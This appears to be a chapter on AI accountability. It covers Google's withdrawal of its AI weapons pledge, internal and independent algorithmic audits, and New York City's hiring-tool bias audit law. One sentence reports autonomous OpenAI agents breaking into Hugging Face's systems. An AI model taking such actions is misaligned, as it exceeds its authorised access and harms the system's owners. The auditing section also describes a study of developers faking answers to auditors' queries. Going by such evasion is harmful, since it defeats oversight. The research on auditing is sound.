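Defenders of public commitments also argue that these give employees something to cite. A manager can easily dismiss an engineer's personal opinion, but would find it more awkward to dismiss a promise the company has made to its customers. Several studies in the review offer some support for this, quoting practitioners who first realised that responsible AI mattered when their company introduced a policy on it. But the promise helps only while it stays in place, and the company can usually withdraw it.

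### How Google withdrew a promise

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, which it described as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. It listed seven aims and four kinds of AI application it would not pursue, including weapons and certain forms of surveillance. It also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

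The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to the Washington Post report *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google removed the list on 4 February.

| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Revised principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technology whose main purpose is to injure people | No specific ban |
| Surveillance | No technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific ban |
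| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Human oversight and other measures to align with those principles |
| Risk of overall harm | Proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Similar weighing of benefits and risks |
| Unfair bias | A separate principle, listing characteristics such as race, gender and income | One phrase in a clause on testing and safeguards |

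Google therefore went from ruling out weapons to considering them case by case. The change to its principle on bias attracted less notice. ConductAtlas' *Avoid unfair bias in AI systems*, a record of Google's wording in September 2026, shows that the company still promises to avoid unfair bias. But the principle no longer mentions income, which an employee could once have cited when objecting to a product that disadvantaged poorer users.

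Google announced the change in *Responsible AI* and gave several reasons for it. AI was a niche research subject when the company wrote the original principles, and billions of people now use it. Governments and international bodies have since published their own frameworks, which companies can follow. Google also described a global competition for AI leadership, which it thought democracies should win. It said that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

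Only the last reason clearly explains why Google had to drop its ban on weapons. Someone could sincerely believe that democracies need AI weapons to defend themselves, and that a company that refuses to help makes them less safe. The spread of AI is a good reason to review rules written in 2018, but it could equally justify stricter ones. Google now bases its annual progress report on one of the newer frameworks, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but that framework is also voluntary.

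AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google dropped the promise weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration, though the timing doesn't prove a connection. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) calls the decision a dangerous precedent. Google had said from the start that its approach might change. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking its word, but it also means that nobody should have relied on the promise to last.

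In April 2026, Google announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified military work. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation, reports that the contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract excludes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight and control.

The old pledge might not have prevented this contract. It covered technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, which isn't the purpose of a general-purpose model, even if an army uses it to plan an attack. Google had also said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in other areas. In 2021, while the pledge was in force, Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud services to Israel. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the deal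 barred both companies from denying their services to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google has said that the work isn't aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks related to weapons or intelligence.

Employees did invoke the principles. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She resigned in October and told the BBC that she had lost faith in the company "being true to its stated ethical values". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which reproduces much of the BBC's report, also quotes Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned earlier that month and thought Google seemed to have no right to veto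 how the Pentagon used its AI.

Google also invoked the principles. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company checks such contracts against them and that employees have safe channels for raising concerns. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, another former researcher, describes opposing the deal from inside the company and recalls that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the principles "haven't changed". The revised wording is loose enough that the two sides can disagree about whether the contract complies, and Google's management decides which interpretation applies.

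The principles therefore helped employees explain their objections but gave them no way to enforce them. Speaking publicly was also risky. Liguori said that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Breese reports that by November her case had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

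## What can an outside audit establish that a developer's own review cannot?

Google's managers decide whether Google has kept its AI principles, and outsiders have to take their word for it. An audit can check such claims by comparing how a system behaves, or how people built it, with a standard set beforehand. Who makes the comparison matters because insiders can see more than outsiders but usually have more reason to withhold bad findings.

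### Who does the audit, and who pays for it

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff review its system. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires another firm to review it. In a third-party audit, the reviewer is a regulator, journalist, charity or researcher with no tie to the system's developer or user.

| | Internal | Commissioned | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors can usually see | Code, data, design documents and the people who wrote them | Whatever the contract allows | The system's outputs, and any records they can obtain |
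| When they usually see it | Before launch | Before or after launch | After launch |
| Why they might hold something back | Their jobs and their employer's reputation | Future contracts and confidentiality clauses | Fear of legal action |

Third-party auditors have little reason to protect the developer, though they may favour dramatic findings or questions that interest other academics. Companies can also expose these auditors to legal risk. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and that the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups.

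The label "third-party audit" can mislead, because many people also use it for a hired consultant's review. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the audited party pays for most algorithmic audits described as third-party. The paper instead grades independence on a scale. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by review by a second team under the same management, and then by a separate organisation that the audited party pays. An auditor ranks highest if someone else appoints and pays them and they have an enforceable right of access.

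### The best version of self-review

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a demanding procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy whose client wants software to screen reports of child abuse.

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the tool is for, which of the company's principles apply, and what similar tools have done elsewhere. An ethics board that includes outside experts and people from marginalised groups considers who might be harmed.
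2. Mapping. They record who is responsible for each part and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists how a product could fail and what would follow. Here, a false positive could break up a family and a false negative could leave a child to die.
3. Collecting documents. They check that the developers have described where the training data came from and how well the model performs for different groups.
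4. Testing. They try inputs chosen to make the tool fail, check its results for a range of families, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers, or advise the company to drop the project. A permanent file keeps the reasons for each decision.

An internal auditor could have questioned the health-care algorithm's target variable before any hospital used the tool, which an outsider could hardly have done. The auditor's file would also preserve the reasoning that Do-Ngoc and Carmel wanted teams to record.

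But the procedure doesn't specify how close two groups' error rates have to be, or which kind of error matters more. Raji, Smart and colleagues call which error matters more a question about values, which nobody can answer until the organisation has stated its own. They also admit that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". The final report goes to the company's leaders, who can launch the product anyway, and the public may never learn that it exists.

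### What independence adds

A developer's staff sometimes find a problem but can't make it public. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers on its internal AI team, whom it had blocked from publishing criticism of large language models. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. An independent auditor might have known less than these employees but could have published its findings.

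Other organisations never check their models for bias, and a good internal review procedure doesn't help if nobody starts it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. CNAF, the French benefits agency, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Both organisations were using their models to assess people who depended on welfare.

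Independent auditors can also run the same test on competing products. A company that reviews itself chooses its own data and measure, so a customer can't compare one firm's "95% accurate" with another's.

### The face-analysis audits

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard test collection and 86.2% of another. Such a collection can hide a serious fault. If darker-skinned women appear in 5% of the photographs, an error rate of 34.7% for them adds less than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

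Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a collection of face photos that was more balanced by gender and skin type than existing benchmarks, and used it to test commercial gender classification programs. The programs misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but of no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The researchers named the companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and all three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested those versions in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, so none of the three companies' rates could still have been above about 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had higher error rates for the same group, at 31.37% and 22.50%.

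This is fairly good evidence that publicity works, although nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) later showed that the improvement was narrow. It tested three companies' programs in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the groups each program handled best and worst.

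| | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai, with no earlier public audit | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap that auditors had publicised, but they still had a very large gap on a task nobody had publicised. Clarifai's smaller gap for age is not reassuring, because it guessed age correctly only 55% of the time. Raji, Gebru and colleagues also doubted whether companies should improve gender classification at all, because it can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed.

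The audits influenced other testing. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes follow-up studies that found similar disparities in other commercial vision systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested face recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did, it found that some programs misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

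### An audit from start to finish

An auditor has to begin with a question narrow enough to answer. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than "Is there bias?" The auditor should also specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole decision process, including the caseworker who reads the score.

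In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) want auditors to use public criteria, precise enough that the evidence shows clearly whether a system meets each one. "The false positive rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points" would qualify, but "The model treats men and women fairly" would be too vague.

An auditor needs access to the outputs, the model, the data and, for most fairness criteria, what happened to people. Outcomes can be the hardest to get. A welfare office, for example, seldom learns how many unflagged applications contained mistakes. To estimate a false negative rate, someone would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged applicants, which would impose on them the burden the city wants to avoid.

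An auditor can run tests or check those the company has run. Lam and colleagues, who were all affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, prefer checking. It is cheaper, and they argue that auditors judge a test more impartially if they did not run it. That is reasonable when a company has a strong internal team, but otherwise an auditor who only reads documents may never discover what the company failed to test.

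Lam and colleagues say that most auditors publish neither their results nor their methods, often because clients insist on confidentiality. A public summary can give the criterion, the data and each group's result without revealing trade secrets.

Last, the operator should have to repair the system, withdraw it, or explain publicly why it will do neither. The auditor should then test again. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, and it took repeated audits to show that the company had not.

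### What outputs alone can't show

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare several kinds of access.

| What the auditor can examine | What this can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Missing groups and badly collected records | How the model behaves, since the same data can produce many different models |
| Training procedure | What the developers told the model to aim for | How the model behaves |
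| Structure of the model, without its learned values | Which inputs it uses and how its parts connect | Whether it meets a given standard |
| Outputs of the trained model, for cases the auditor submits | How this particular model treats those cases | Why the developers built it that way, and how to repair it |
| The trained model with its learned values | How it reaches its outputs | What the developers intended |

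They conclude that auditors should at least be able to submit cases of their choice and see the outputs, because only the trained model shows how the system will treat people. They compare this to crash-testing a car. Such testing exposes few trade secrets, and the same test works on rival products.

Testing a finished system doesn't show why its developers designed it as they did. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have asked about the weighting years earlier.

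Outputs alone would also have been misleading for the health-care algorithm, whose bias appeared only when researchers compared its scores with patients' illnesses.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models and simulated auditors estimating the difference between two groups' average predictions, the gap used to check demographic parity. Provided the auditor had enough computing power, raising the number of test cases from 4 to 100 cut the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor checking demographic parity should therefore ask for more cases before asking for the internals. The experiment didn't cover error rates, which also require data on real outcomes.

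The results were very different in a second experiment, where the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's output for a different case. Simulated auditors who saw only yes-or-no outputs detected this no better than chance. Seeing inside the model generally helped, although access to one of its layers added almost nothing. Even with full access, the auditors could tell a faked answer from an honest one only about 70% of the time on average. These were artificial models with five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

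The later experiments show that software's answers to an auditor are sure to match its behavior in practice only if the auditor queries the system actually in use. Cen and Alur had thought that the two would always match for software, unlike for a hiring manager. Deeper access does not guarantee accurate evidence by itself, because a company can alter its records before handing them over. An auditor can reduce the risk of being misled by comparing the answers with logs of real decisions, preferably logs kept by someone other than the company.

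Auditors can often get the information they need without taking the model or the records away, which helps answer companies' objection that access exposes trade secrets and personal data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition programs through an interface that leaves the models with their developers. When journalists tested Amsterdam's model, the city kept its applicants' records.

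### Can an auditor do anything about incompatible criteria?

A harder objection is that auditors face the same conflict between fairness criteria as developers. If a tool can't have both equal predictive values and equal error rates, an auditor who requires both will fail almost every tool, and requiring only one means favoring one definition of fairness over another. The invented system with Groups A and B would pass a test of predictive value but fail a test of false positive rates. Whether it was certified as "fair" would therefore depend mainly on which test the auditor chose.

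An auditor can still measure a system when fairness criteria conflict, although the conflict limits what a certificate can mean. The auditor can publish every rate for every group, so that the company can't quote only the flattering ones and people who disagree about fairness can argue from the same figures. Lighthouse Reports did this for Amsterdam. It obtained counts of right and wrong flags for eight demographic comparisons in three datasets, before and after the city reweighted its training data. Readers could see that the gap the city cared about had shrunk while another had grown.

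If an auditor reports the result of every test, some of the differences are likely to be due to chance. When an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a system with no real disparities, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The auditor should therefore say in advance which test will decide the verdict, and report the other results without basing the verdict on them.

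An auditor can also check whether the operator chose its criterion before seeing the results, gave reasons for the choice, and consulted the people affected. Two systems with identical figures could deserve different verdicts on this point. Amsterdam explained its choice, so outsiders could dispute its reasoning. The practitioners who ran every metric in a toolkit and reported the reassuring ones had no such reasoning to examine.

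An auditor can most usefully test the data and the target variable. A hospital can't blame the impossibility theorems for its decision to predict cost when it wants to find sick people, and a city can't blame them if its staff disagree about which applications deserve investigation. An auditor could give the same files to two caseworkers separately and count how often they disagree. If they disagree often, the model is learning from unreliable labels, and every fairness measure based on those labels is doubtful too.

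The operator or the legislature still has to decide how many innocent people a city may investigate to find one faulty claim, but an audit makes it harder to hide that decision in the software.

### When the company chooses the data

A company that supplies the data for its own audit can leave out the years or customers that make it look bad. It may also benefit from supplying very little data. Suppose a rule allows a gap of five percentage points, and a hiring tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women. With 100 applicants of each sex, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the auditor can't show that the true gap is above five. With 10,000 of each, the margin is about 1.2 points, and the auditor can show that the tool breaks the rule.

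Cen and Alur explain that the outcome of an audit depends on who has to prove what. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the company does best by handing over as little data as possible. The company has to produce enough data to clear itself if the auditor presumes noncompliance. This is harsher on small employers, since even honest ones may have few applicants. A reasonable compromise would be to let auditors choose the period and the sample, and to have them report "not enough evidence" instead of a pass.

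### What financial auditing gets right and wrong

Accountants have dealt with many of these problems for longer. Public companies in the United States must let auditors see their records and apply common standards, and investors can read the auditors' reports. But the companies choose and pay their auditors.

The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as for its audit, and Andersen was afraid of losing such a lucrative client. Many people think this conflict of interest contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then created a board to oversee auditors and required audit firms to rotate the partner in charge of each audit.

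Other industries offer more direct evidence that payment matters. Raji, Xu and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Motorists who could choose their emissions tester tended to avoid stations that failed cars. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards firms they had inspected before. Rotating auditors has had mixed results, because each new auditor has to learn the business.

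AI auditing still lacks most of these safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing several from finance, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. Lam and colleagues would count an auditor paid by the audited company as independent if strict safeguards are in place. The trial suggests that a central fund would be safer. Whoever pays, the company must not control the inquiry. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days in OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public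 information from their report.

AI auditors also lack financial auditors' broad agreement on how to do the work. Without it, two competent auditors may reach opposite verdicts, and a company can seek out the more lenient auditor. Even a written code may not produce agreement. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial, so they could probably improve AI audits too. But if standards are too detailed, auditors start following them as a checklist and stop noticing problems the standards omit.

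If auditors are fallible, someone has to check them too. The accounting scholar Michael Power called this a "regress of mistrust". Publishing the data and method partly solves the problem, because anyone can then check the audit. ProPublica made a mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, and Barenstein found it because the data were public.

### False reassurance

A weak audit can be worse than none if people believe it. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that examined its documents for a single assessment but did not independently evaluate its data or models. The company handled the publicity and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. Clearview AI advertised that it was "100% accurate" for every demographic group, according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even perfect accuracy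 would not have resolved the main complaint against Clearview, which was about how it had collected people's photographs.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools, which it describes as too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

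Auditors can lower this risk by stating what they didn't test as prominently as what they did, and by giving each result an expiry date. A regulator could also ban companies from advertising an audit without linking to the full summary. A job applicant could then see that an auditor had read the documents for one assessment but never run the software.

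## Did New York City's compulsory bias audits work?

New York City was the first place in the world to make employers audit commercial hiring software for bias. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Researchers have since found few published audits, and the city has done little to make employers comply.

### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help decide whom to hire or promote. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that screening applicants counts as a decision, so leaving the final choice to a manager doesn't exempt an employer. Searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply doesn't count, because those people haven't applied yet.

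The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer is therefore covered if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and work experience 30% each, but not if it gives the same score 30% and the interview 40%.

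A covered tool needs an audit no more than a year old. The auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either, and can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors, and employers or vendors can hire their own, so most of these audits are commissioned by those companies, which creates a conflict of interest.

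Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their website, or link to one. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category of sex and race, and how each category fared. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 does not forbid any audit result. Under it, an employer can publish figures that show a large disparity and keep using the tool, although the employer may be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination.

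### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

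Readers usually compare these ratios with the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example just passes. If it had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". It is not the legal test for discrimination, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 may have a lawful explanation, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose in court. The rule also doesn't account for sample size. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 50 against 40 about one time in six. Local Law 144 requires the calculation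 on which the rule depends but doesn't mention the rule.

The impact ratio is also easy to misread. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of a plagiarism detector, where being "selected" means being flagged for plagiarism. If such a tool flagged 2% of men and 4% of women, men would have an impact ratio of 0.5 even though they were treated better.

### What the ratio leaves out

The city chose to compare selection rates, a version of demographic parity, which Chouldechova thought well suited to hiring. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, this measure is also practical because an auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. Employers rarely learn this about the people they reject.

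But the ratio doesn't measure how accurately a tool predicts job performance. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group would do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants advanced | 45 | 25 |
| Good applicants rejected | 5 | 25 |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 5 | 25 |
| Unsuitable applicants rejected | 45 | 25 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of good applicants rejected | 10% | 50% |
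| Share of advanced applicants who are good | 90% | 50% |

Both groups have an impact ratio of 1, so the audit would show no disparity. Yet the tool does no better than chance for women, and it rejects good female applicants five times as often as good male ones. The women who advance also do the job worse on average than the men who advance, which could convince managers that women are poor hires. An audit of error rates or predictive value would reveal the problem, but Local Law 144 doesn't require either measure.

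Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company Eticas.ai sells software for these audits, also note that the ratio describes one step in a longer process. It can show who the software ranked highly, but not who got a job offer.

### Why the median can hide bias

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. The impact ratio compares those shares. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores instead.

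In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show that both measures can miss large differences. In one example, two groups have the same average and median, but one group's scores vary more. The table applies this to women and men whose scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, both with an average of 50 but with standard deviations of 6 for women and 14 for men.

| Employer's cut-off | Women above it | Men above it | Lower impact ratio |
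|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80, for men |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20, for women |

The audit would report a ratio of 1.00 whatever cut-off the employer used. An employer with many applicants for each job would probably use a high cut-off, which in this example would advance nearly five men for every woman if equal numbers of each applied.

The problem also occurs in real data. Filippi and colleagues obtained scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They checked each model once by sex and once by ethnicity. In three of these 20 checks, the company's cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group while the median measure showed no problem. This happened even though the cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the two measures ought to agree most closely.

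The researchers worked for Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits, so they were criticising a calculation their own employer sells. They suggested averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting how many cut-offs give a ratio of at least 0.8. Either measure would reveal the bias in the table. But if an employer knows its cut-off, reporting the ratio at that cut-off would be simpler and more informative for applicants.

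### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city had no public collection of audits, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track job applicants, though the law may not cover much of that software.

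As published, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the result sets with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

This doesn't mean that half the tools broke the law. A full audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. With that many comparisons, some will be low by chance, particularly for small groups. An earlier study of 13 reports found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a few low ratios can be spread over many audits.

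The published figures are also less reliable than they look. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data (records of real applicants) and 16% used test data created or collected for the audit. The source of the data in the rest was unclear. The city allows test data when an employer has too few real records, but sets no standards for it. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so that audit was unlikely to detect bias even if the tool was biased against real applicants.

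Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool records from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. An employer with 200 applicants in a pool of 100,000 could treat women far worse than the other employers did without visibly changing the result. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data was the employer's own. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports of DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue's tools, and the reports appeared to share some results. Pooling could be an innocent explanation, but the reports didn't make clear whether it was the reason.

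In 83% of audits, the calculations also left out some applicants who hadn't stated their race or sex. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered everyone else. The city forbids auditors to guess the missing information, but including these applicants could change the results. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's, and another 20 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 20 are women and none advanced, the women's rate falls to 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If all 20 advanced instead, the women's rate rises to 65/120, or about 54%, which is higher than the men's 50%.

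Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each audit that included the necessary numbers. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, but this extreme case requires all the missing applicants to belong to the same group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure dropped to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing applicants advanced, which employers should know, but the law doesn't require them to.

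The rules also let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The aim is to avoid unreliable figures, but a percentage is a poor test of reliability. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, a group just under the limit would have almost 2,000 members, enough for a reliable selection rate. The applicants left out are often Native American or Pacific Islander. In a pool that matched the city's population, auditors could also leave out men and women of two or more races when calculating results for combinations of sex and race.

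Some auditors didn't follow the formula. The most selected group should have a ratio of 1 and every other group a lower one, yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these came from DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where the group used for comparison was not always the most selected. Employers must also publish the date they began using a tool, but the researchers couldn't find it for 86% of the audits.

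### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each, in October and November 2023. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

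The study doesn't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer without one may not use such software, or may give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has hidden or decided not to publish. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

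Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right. But employers decide this themselves, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the decision. Whether the law applies depends on how an employer weighs one factor against another within its own hiring process. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

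The sample mostly consisted of employers that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices emailed to applicants. But they described the search as frustrating even though they were trained and knew what to look for, so an ordinary applicant would probably give up much sooner.

The published audits may be the favorable ones. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. Withholding a bad result can be rational, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio could give evidence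 to people who want to sue the employer for much more. If the city rarely fines anyone, employers have even less reason to publish bad results.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

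The department relied mainly on complaints, and its complaint line didn't work. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general information number, to report problems with hiring tools, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

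The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how the companies posted the results. None of these has been proved, and one company could account for several. Still, borderline judgements alone can't easily explain the difference, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had also taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it was checking companies that had at least published something.

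DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because few people will complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using, and most of those who called would not have reached the department. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and closer review of audits. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

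Timko and Schmidt report that the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative, though the department rarely did so. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

The department has more capacity now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, among other precautions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department will have to divide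 its attention between hiring audits and personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Can the city repair the law?

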